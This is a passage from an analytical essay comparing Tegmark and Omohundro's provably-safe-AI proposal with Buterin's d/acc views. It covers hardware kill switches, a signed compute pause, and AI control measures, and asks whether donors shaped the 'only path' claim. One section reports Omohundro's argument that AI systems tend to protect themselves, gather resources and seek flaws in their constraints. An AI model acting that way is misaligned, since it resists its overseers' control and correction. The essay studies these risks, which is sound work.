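Buterin is much more guarded than Tegmark and Omohundro about what a proof achieves. To most people, he argues, "correct" means that software does what its makers intended, but nobody can put a human intention into a computer and compare the software with it. He sees tests, type systems and proofs as ways of stating the same intention several times and checking that the statements agree. If ten friends each write down a property that a program ought to have, and the program provably has all ten, a serious misunderstanding is less likely but still possible. He imagines ten versions of Ethereum's core software that are provably equivalent but all contain the same fatal flaw.

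He also collects cases in which verified software failed:

- In 2011, researchers found that CompCert, a formally verified compiler, could produce an instruction containing the number −44,432. The instruction had only 16 bits for that number, which is enough for values down to −32,768. CompCert's description of the processor had left out the limit.
- A version of the same compiler had a bug that printed the instruction "nand" as "and", which reverses the result. The researchers found it by compiling randomly generated programs.
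- In November 2025, an engineer reported that a cryptography library from Cryspen, one of the companies taking part in Signal Shot, produced different keys on different machines from the same input. The fault was in a part of the library that the proofs didn't fully cover.

Each of these products had proofs and was still wrong, which is evidence against a rule that lets a machine act whenever it has a valid certificate. Using proofs still makes sense, since people found and fixed the failures and the proved parts of such software tend to be very reliable.

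Buterin's plan allows for such failures. He expects software to divide into a small "secure core", which people verify as thoroughly as they can, and a large, unreliable remainder that runs with as few permissions as possible. Operating system kernels and Ethereum would be cores, and he hopes that some hardware will be too. Tegmark and Omohundro's gate in front of an untrusted AI has much the same structure, but Buterin writes that users are free to do without a secure core and trust their money and data to badly written software if they prefer.

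### Who the chip obeys

Both camps want hardware that resists tampering and that outsiders can verify. They want it for nearly opposite reasons.

In a September 2025 essay, Buterin called for software, hardware and biotechnology to be open and verifiable, ideally by the people who use them. Owners of a chip built this way can confirm that it has no back door, which protects them from manufacturers, governments and hackers. Under the 2023 plan, chips refuse to run unproved programs in order to protect other people from the chips' owners.

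Protecting a user's private keys and enforcing a regulator's rules take similar engineering. A sensor that detects someone drilling into a chip can help with either. Buterin's money could therefore help develop the provably compliant hardware that the 2023 plan requires, even if he would object to making it compulsory.

If the hardware worked, Tegmark and Omohundro's use of proof would answer his complaint that guards are fragile, but it would worsen the problem he calls "authoritarian". He calls guards fragile because people can trick or retrain an AI model. A DNA synthesiser with a proof-checking gate would be much harder to fool, since no clever wording makes an invalid proof valid. But people can escape a bad rule if the lock is weak, and a lock that even a superintelligence can't break would also hold against citizens, journalists and a future government that wanted to change the rule.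 Tegmark and Omohundro's meta-contracts would control how people amend the rules, but whoever controlled the amendment process would have enormous power.

Buterin would accept compulsory hardware as a fallback. In *d/acc* (2025), he says he would start with legal liability for the users, sellers and developers of AI. If he became convinced that this wasn't enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years at a critical moment. Each industrial AI machine would contain a chip that lets it run only if three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties, have all signed a permission that week. The same signatures would work for every machine, so nobody could keep their own running while shutting down a rival's.

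This is very close to the throttle and kill switch in the 2023 paper, which also rely on expiring digital tokens. It also resembles the hardware controls that Aguirre would use to enforce his caps. The important differences are what the chip checks and whether a regulator can favour some parties over others.

| | Tegmark and Omohundro's rule | Aguirre's caps | Buterin's "soft pause" |
|---|---|---|---|
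| What officials or chips check | Whether a program has a valid safety proof | How much computing someone has done | Whether three bodies have signed this week |
| Duration | Permanent | Until governments agree to lift the caps | One or two years |
| Machines covered | Powerful computers, and dangerous equipment such as DNA synthesisers | Large AI systems | Industrial AI hardware |
| Exceptions for favoured users | Possible | Possible | Very difficult by design |

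The last row matters a great deal to Buterin because he thinks militaries are the most likely source of a superintelligence disaster, and governments usually exempt their militaries from safety rules. If a system judges each program separately, the authority that approves specifications can easily exempt the army by approving a looser one for it. A meta-contract could forbid this, but the governments with the strongest militaries would have to agree to it.

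The soft pause has weaknesses too. All three bodies must sign, so any one of them could shut down most of the world's AI. A late signature could also cause a shutdown by accident. The three bodies would have to provide 156 signatures a year, and if each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of arriving late, the chance of at least one accidental shutdown in a year would be about 14%. A grace period would reduce this risk, but it would also slow a real emergency stop.

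More fundamentally, a pause works only for a limited time. Buterin expects that anything possible on a supercomputer today will probably be possible on a laptop five years later. If the supercomputer is 100,000 times as powerful as today's laptop, the gap closes by a factor of ten every year, so cutting computing power by 90–99% sets AI back by only one or two years. Buterin accepts this, and calls liability and the pause "temporary stopgaps" while people build better defences.

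His estimate is a much bigger problem for the 2023 plan, which is meant to be permanent. If laptops can soon run dangerous AI, a rule that applies only to data centres will stop working. Regulators would have to extend it to laptops and perhaps phones, which is the "dystopian effort" that Buterin designed his scheme to avoid. As Tegmark and Omohundro could reply, the gates on drones and DNA synthesisers would still work whatever computer the attacker used, which makes those gates more durable than the plan's restrictions on AI chips.

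### Could open tools replace the rule?

Buterin lists three ways an AI might take over the world: hacking computers, creating a plague, or persuading people to trust it or to distrust one another. Voluntary defences look much more promising against some of these than others.

Buterin's best case is cybersecurity. A bank with verified software is harder to break into wherever the attack comes from, so it gains protection without controlling anyone else's computer. The main difficulty is getting everybody to upgrade. Buterin suggests making the owners of equipment liable if an AI takes it over and uses it to cause a catastrophe. A hospital or power company would then have a financial reason to buy verified software, and its insurer would have a reason to require it. This would spread proofs widely without requiring chips that block unproved code. However, a catastrophe could easily cost more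 than the owner is worth, and liability gives the owner no extra financial reason to prevent damage beyond that amount.

Biological attacks are harder to defend against, because attackers need only one working laboratory, while defenders have to protect whole populations. Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042 in which heavy air filtering has already reduced transmission. Pocket testers detect the virus, 60% of people wear masks or stay at home when they should, and the outbreak dies out.

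If those 60% infect nobody, transmission falls by 60%, and the outbreak shrinks only if each case would otherwise have infected fewer than 2.5 people. If filtering has already halved transmission, that limit rises to five people per case without any defences, which would be enough for many strains of flu. Measles infects 12 to 18 in a population without immunity, and someone designing a weapon could aim for that. Better filters and higher compliance would raise the limit, but a gate that stops a synthesiser from making the virus would still be very valuable.

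Persuasion is the hardest case for both sides. Buterin puts his hopes in tools such as Community Notes, which lets users of X add context to misleading posts, and prediction markets. These may help people judge public claims, but they do little to protect someone an AI is manipulating in a private conversation. Tegmark and Omohundro's rule wouldn't do much better, because nobody knows how to write a specification that separates manipulation from honest advice.

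Open tools therefore seem able to replace the rule for much of cybersecurity, but probably not for biology. A narrow requirement for DNA synthesisers would be a reasonable compromise. It would cover a limited number of specialised machines, leave people free to run whatever software they like, and avoid the need to ban open models. Buterin could still reasonably worry that people would get around it, but his filters and testers would provide other layers of defence if it failed.

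Supporters of the full rule have more to prove. Because they want to stop attacks completely, they need to show that the rule can reach almost every powerful machine. If the world had 10 million powerful AI chips and the rule covered 99% of them, the remaining 100,000 would fill a very large data centre. Buterin's soft pause can tolerate a gap of that size because it aims only to slow AI down. Supporters of the full rule also need to show that the governments in charge would apply it to their own armed forces and give up some control over what it forbids. As a practical first test, several rival countries could put the same controls on their own military data centres and let one another's inspectors check them.

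Buterin has to show that defences can spread before they are needed. He writes that the most compelling criticism of his original proposal came from AI safety researchers, who said that it might work over half a century but that superintelligence could be only a few years away. Air filters, verified hospital systems and open chips all take years to install, even once they are invented and funded. His side could start with an easier test than a pandemic: equip a few towns with filters and testers, and measure whether they have much less flu than similar towns without them.

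## Did the funding shape how provable safety was presented?

Buterin, the Institute's largest donor, is much more cautious than Tegmark about what proofs can do, so the only-path claim probably did not come from him. But funding can also affect a message by helping some people get a platform, or by giving researchers a reason to sound certain. The dates and wording suggest that the claim came more from Tegmark and Omohundro's long-held views than from any donor. Omohundro was promoting provable safety before the Institute existed, and Tegmark left out the word "only" when he presented the idea at two later conferences.

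### Omohundro before the Institute

In his 2011 slides *Design Principles for Safe AGI*, Omohundro proposed first building limited AI systems with provable safety properties on ordinary hardware, then using them to design better hardware for the next generation and a "global immune system". Tegmark and his co-founders set up the Institute three years later.

Omohundro developed the plan in *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good* (2013), which he and Tegmark later named as one of the sources of their approach. He argued that rational AI systems tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and copy themselves, whatever their designers intended. He therefore proposed that early systems be proven to run only on specified hardware, use only specified resources and shut down under specified conditions. In *The Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy is a positive way forward* (2013), he compared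 these systems to the wooden form that holds up a stone arch until the builders finish it. Each safe system would help people design a more powerful system and prove it safe.

In *We can build safe systems using mathematical proof* (2013), an excerpt from the same paper, Omohundro called proof the "best current technique" for guaranteeing safety. But because a cosmic ray can flip a bit in a computer's memory, he thought the most anyone could hope for from a physical system was a strict limit on the probability of harm. He also warned that an AI with a motive to break its constraints would look for situations in which the model behind the proof was wrong. He therefore wanted AI systems to have goals that made them willing to obey, as well as proofs that they would.

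In a blog post of 11 July 2015, *Formal Methods for AI Safety*, Omohundro argued that nobody should deploy an advanced AI without a very convincing argument for its safety, and that such an argument, if rigorously correct, is a mathematical proof. He admitted that this would be hard, but called it "just the only path that appears to be open to us".

This claim is about when people can responsibly deploy an AI, whereas the 2023 title is about whether they can control one at all. Omohundro allowed that an AI taught morality by reinforcement learning "might be safe", but he couldn't see how anyone would become sure enough of it. That position is easier to defend than the later title, although a convincing argument about a physical machine also needs measurements and inspections, which no proof can replace.

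### Tegmark's route through neural networks

Tegmark came to provable safety by trying to make neural networks understandable. In July 2018 he gave a talk called "Intelligible Intelligence & Beneficial Intelligence" at a large AI conference in Stockholm. According to an attendee's notes, *Impressions and Links from IJCAI, ECAI 2018* (2018), he talked about how hard it is to trust AI systems that people don't understand, and about the Institute's Musk-funded research grants. The notes are short and don't mention proof, though he may have discussed it.

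Five days after the talk, Tegmark began a two-year research project, also called "Intelligible Intelligence", funded by the Templeton World Charity Foundation rather than the Institute. The foundation's *Intelligible Intelligence* describes the aim as turning neural networks into simple code that people can understand, or that "traditional formal software verification tools can analyze". The foundation had invited projects that would let people fully understand machines' seemingly moral decisions. The part of the invitation quoted in *Intelligible Intelligence* doesn't mention verification, so Tegmark probably added that himself. If so, he was already connecting neural networks with formal verification for a funder that hadn't asked him to.

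In his undated profile on the Institute's website, Tegmark calls replacing black-box networks with intelligible intelligence "our best shot at beneficial AGI", which does not rule out other methods. He uses "only" in the profile to describe what he himself would need before trusting a superintelligence, and other people might reasonably accept less.

### The 2023 title and its readers

Omohundro had earlier qualified the claim with "appears", and Tegmark had used "I" to present it as his own view. Their 2023 paper words the claim most strongly in its title, which has neither qualifier. The section that argues for the claim uses "likely" and "may be".

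The order matters because anyone who cites the paper repeats "the only path to controllable AGI" from its title, and very few of them will mention the "may be" around page ten.

However, two early summaries of the paper gave little attention to the claim, even though it was in the title. The Decoder reported that the two researchers had outlined "a possible way" to develop advanced AI safely and explained the provable contracts and the bioterrorism example, but it didn't mention that they thought it was the only way. The commentator Stephen Downes gave the full title and called it "quite a good paper", but he drew attention to its modest goals, such as better cybersecurity and privacy. Two summaries don't represent all the coverage.

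### What later audiences heard

The Institute promoted the paper within weeks. On 6 October 2023 it released a podcast interview of about two hours, *Steve Omohundro on Provably Safe AGI*. It introduced Omohundro as the co-author of a paper with "FLI President Max Tegmark", so listeners could see the connection. The published topic list includes "Can we guarantee safety?" and "Risks of totalitarianism", but not whether there are other paths to safe AGI.

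Tegmark also presented the idea in a TED talk. In its notes for the podcast version, *How to keep AI under control* (2023), TED promises "an optimistic vision for how we can keep AI under control". According to Video Highlight's machine-made summary, *How to Keep AI Under Control*, he argued that guardrails may not hold against a superintelligence and that provably safe AI is possible but will take time and work. He also said that many of AI's benefits don't require superintelligence, and that people should pause the race towards it. Mayer's LessWrong response, *Thoughts on Max Tegmark's AI verification* (2023), describes the proposal as "a method to make AI systems safe". These sources don't establish whether Tegmark used the word "only" on stage, because a summary can easily omit a word.

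The transcripts of Tegmark's conference talks are better evidence. In December 2023 he introduced provable safety as "a radical approach" and didn't call it the only one. He did propose that AGI without provable safety bounds should be illegal, but in the same sentence he weakened this to "without quantitative safety bounds at least". He compared this to the rule against selling drugs when nobody knows what percentage of patients will have side effects.

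Drug companies establish those percentages with clinical trials on a sample of patients, and regulators approve many drugs that harm a small number of people. A law modelled on drug approval could therefore accept a numerical estimate of risk based on tests, which the 2023 paper had said was not enough. Three months after that paper, Tegmark was asking lawmakers for something much less strict than provable safety and closer to guaranteed safe AI.

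In his 2025 talk, Tegmark pitched provable safety as a "technical vision". He contrasted it mainly with racing to build superintelligence and deploying whatever neural networks result, and said little about other ways of making AI safe. The wording was softer than in 2023, but he showed just as much enthusiasm for the research.

### The AI Safety Index

The Institute's best-known publication on AI companies is its *AI Safety Index*, in which a panel of outside experts grades the companies' safety practices. The 2024 edition covered six companies, and the latest, from July 2026, covers nine. If the Institute had wanted to spread the claim that provable safety is the only path, it could have marked companies down for having no proofs.

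The funding did not obviously shape how provable safety was presented. None of the 33 indicator titles in the summer 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* mentions proof or formal verification. A company could earn credit for verification under "Technical AI Safety Research", but it could earn the same credit for other work. The *AI Safety Index* recommends that every company publish "a first concrete plan, however imperfect" for controlling AGI, which is a much lower standard than the guarantee of success that Tegmark and Omohundro had demanded of other approaches.

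Later editions contain more demands for numbers. The winter edition, also titled *AI Safety Index* (2025), criticises company leaders for talking about extreme risks without producing "quantitative safety plans". It advises Anthropic to replace loosely defined criteria with quantitative thresholds tied to risk. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) repeats this advice and also recommends measurable thresholds to OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta.

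A quantitative threshold is much weaker than a quantitative guarantee. For example, a company might promise to stop a release if its model makes novices 10 percentage points more likely to succeed at a dangerous laboratory task. The company can check this threshold with an experiment and so know when to act, but the threshold doesn't put an upper limit on the chance that the model will help cause a pandemic. A guarantee would need such a limit, and nobody has shown how to calculate one for a large language model.

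Some of the panel's reasoning resembles Tegmark and Omohundro's. In the 2026 edition, panellists questioned the companies' reliance on interpretability and on monitoring a model's written reasoning, because "detection is not prevention". A provable contract would be a form of prevention, but so would limiting computing power or deciding not to build the system, and the panellists don't say that prevention requires proof.

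Stuart Russell, who has served on the panel for all four editions, comes closest to demanding guarantees. In 2024 he said that nothing the companies were doing gave "any kind of quantitative guarantee of safety", and that giant black boxes might never be able to support one. A year later, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), written for the Institute, reported that Russell was "looking for proof" that companies could reduce the annual risk of losing control to one in a hundred million, the standard he cited for nuclear reactors. Over a century, that would add up to a risk of about one in a million. He contrasted the annual limit with companies' admission that the risk could be one in ten or higher, at least ten million times as high.

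Russell seems to be using "proof" in its everyday sense of convincing evidence, in this case for a number. The number he wants isn't zero, so his demand fits guaranteed safe AI better than the only-path claim. This is unsurprising, since he and Yoshua Bengio, another of the seven graders in 2024, both helped write *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*.

The Institute did include its campaign for a prohibition on superintelligence in the grading. In the winter 2025 edition, one of the 35 indicators was whether a company had endorsed the October 2025 statement calling for that prohibition. The indicator was one of ten in one of six categories, so with equal weights it would have counted for a sixtieth of the total. The reviewers chose their own weights, so its actual effect could have been larger or smaller.

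The Institute describes the panel as independent and says that in 2024 it favoured academics over people from industry to reduce conflicts of interest. But its grants have supported Encode, the campaign group led by the panellist Sneha Revanur, and work with Russell's centre at Berkeley. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that the panel includes several prominent researchers and advocates who already had serious concerns about advanced AI. Agreement between the panel and the Institute is therefore weak evidence that the Institute has persuaded anyone, though none of this shows that the grades are wrong.

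The Index may still influence companies. Tegmark told Axios that the survey behind it was "already having an impact in internal discussions", and noted that more than half of the companies had taken part. Five of nine did so in 2026, compared with five of eight in the previous edition. xAI answered the earlier survey but not this one. Any pressure from the Index is mostly towards clearer thresholds, outside audits and firm promises to pause, none of which requires mathematical proofs.

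### Three explanations for "only"

There are three plausible reasons why Tegmark and Omohundro made such a strong claim:

- **Funders' money produced it.** Donors wanted a bold solution, and the researchers adjusted what they wrote.
- **Two people already believed it and had their own platforms.** Tegmark could publish the idea through organisations he led without having to convince a sceptical funder.
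- **It was a recruiting message.** A title with "only" in it might attract researchers and future donors to a neglected subject.

More than one of these could be true. The dates are a good place to start.

| Years | Money | Message |
|---|---|---|
| 2011–2013 | None from the Institute, which didn't exist yet | Omohundro proposes provably safe systems and calls proof the "best current technique" |
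| 2015 | Musk's gift and the Institute's first grants | Omohundro calls proof the only path that "appears to be open" |
| 2018 | Templeton pays for Tegmark's project | Tegmark wants to turn networks into code that people can understand or verify |
| 2021 | Buterin's gift | – |
| 2023 | The Beneficial AI Foundation raises most of its known revenue | "The only path to controllable AGI" |
| 2024 | The foundation raises much less | Seventeen authors write that their approach "may not be the only route" |

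The row for 2015 gives some support to the idea that money was responsible. Omohundro moved from "best" to "only" in the same month that the Institute announced its first research grants, which gave AI safety researchers a new source of funds. But his post doesn't mention the Institute or ask for money, and verification had only a minor place in that grant round. By then he had been proposing provably safe systems for at least four years, and he wrote that he had been proving properties of programs since 1977. He could have become more convinced of his own programme over that time without a donor's influence.

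The timing in 2023 is harder to interpret. The foundation's tax return gives only its revenue for the whole year, and the paper came out in September. If the money arrived in the spring, donors may have been paying for an ambitious agenda that the authors then felt they had to live up to. If it arrived in December, the paper may have helped to raise it. The donors' names and the dates of their gifts aren't public, so either is possible.

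If funders had wanted to promote the claim that provable safety is the only path, their grantees would probably repeat it. The available examples are milder. Michaud and colleagues, whom Tallinn partly funded, named provably safe AI as their ultimate goal, which does not imply that other approaches would fail. Helia, advertising a job for the Beneficial AI Foundation, the organisation with most reason to promote the claim, sought candidates who were concerned that current approaches to safety "may be inadequate". Many of the Institute's other grantees worked on testing and on aligning neural networks, so the Institute clearly didn't require grantees to agree with Tegmark.

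Even if every grantee had repeated the claim, it would have been hard to know why, because the published papers would look the same whether a funder changed what researchers said or chose researchers who already said it.

People with other sources of money have made claims nearly as strong. Dalrymple, who argued for the "necessity" of guarantees, ran his programme with British government funding. This suggests that the strong view can flourish without the Institute's support, although Dalrymple isn't a fully independent case. Omohundro thanks Dalrymple in the acknowledgements of the 2023 paper, along with Aguirre and Tallinn from the Institute's board. He also thanks Ramana Kumar, who led one of the verification projects the Institute funded in 2015, and David Krueger, who later became one of the Index's graders. The field is so small that it is hard to find anyone in it with no connection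 to the others.

In the 2013 paper, written before the Institute existed, Omohundro had already thanked Tallinn for discussions. If one of them influenced the other, the researcher may well have influenced the donor.

Tegmark and Omohundro wrote "the only path" as a pair, but eight months later they signed a much more cautious text with 15 colleagues. Funding doesn't explain this change well, since the Institute and Tallinn were still supporting AI safety work in 2024. The change is what one would expect if the two held an unusually strong opinion that most of their colleagues didn't share.

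Good evidence also supports the recruiting explanation. Tegmark and Omohundro called their paper a manifesto and used its abstract to invite readers to join the work. In the introduction they complained that the world would spend less than $150 million on AI safety that year and $63 billion on cosmetic surgery. Tegmark ended both conference talks by telling the audience that he was hiring, and in its advertisement the foundation refers applicants to his TED talk for an introduction.

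But Tegmark left the only-path claim out of the two talks in which he recruited most openly, where he would have been most likely to use it if it were a slogan for attracting people. He may have learned that specialists react badly to it, as several LessWrong readers did. The wish to recruit seems more likely to have affected the paper's urgent tone, and perhaps its title, than to have led the authors to their opinion.

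The best overall explanation is that two people who already believed in provable safety stated their view in its strongest form when nobody else had to agree to it. Money then helped the idea reach people. The Institute had a website, a podcast and an audience, and the Beneficial AI Foundation could pay researchers to work on the subject. However, the Institute put far more effort into other messages. In February 2026 it announced a multimillion-dollar national campaign for what it called "commonsense AI safety rules", and the announcement's headline and summary did not mention proof.

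Tegmark is the scientist in this case and also leads two of the organisations that give out the money. The greater danger is therefore that nobody with power over the budget has much reason to object, rather than that a scientist will bend the results to please a donor. An outside funder who received a proposal called "the only path" might have asked why it ruled out other paths. Aguirre and Tallinn could have asked Tegmark the same thing, and may have done, but they were also his friends and co-founders.

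### What research on the field can add

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) treats people who work on AI safety as a community with an "epistemic culture", meaning shared habits for producing and judging knowledge. It describes four ways the community develops and spreads its ideas: online community-building through career advice and web forums, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions.

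Provable safety spread in at least three of these ways. Tegmark and Omohundro wrote a research paper that opened with forecasts from the prediction site Metaculus of AGI as early as 2027. Omohundro defended the idea on LessWrong, and the Beneficial AI Foundation advertised for staff on the Effective Altruism Forum. So the study helps explain how a proposal with little money behind it could become well known among AI safety researchers within a few months.

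The same forums also carried the best objections to the proposal. Dickson's critique and the bet on the unpickable lock reached much the same readers as the original claim.

The study covers a whole community, so it can't show why two authors chose a particular title. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* cites it for the broader point that this community's culture drives much of today's research and policymaking. Even if that is right, the culture could be influential without its donors having chosen each of its opinions.

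Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* raises a related concern, that researchers worried about extreme risks formed their own intellectual community outside the universities and may have lost some of academia's strengths. This applies only partly to provable safety, since Tegmark is a professor at MIT and formal verification is an old academic subject with demanding standards. But those standards determine whether a proof is valid, and specialists in verification have no special authority on whether every other way of controlling AI will fail.

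Researchers could get better evidence about the funders' influence. Dated drafts of the 2023 paper would show when "only" was added to the title, and the foundation could publish the dates and sources of the gifts it received that year. For the wider field, researchers could collect papers on verification and AI safety, remove the names and funding statements, and ask readers to rate how strongly each paper dismisses other approaches. Comparing each author's papers from before and after their first grant would then help show whether funders change people's views or pick people who already agree with them.
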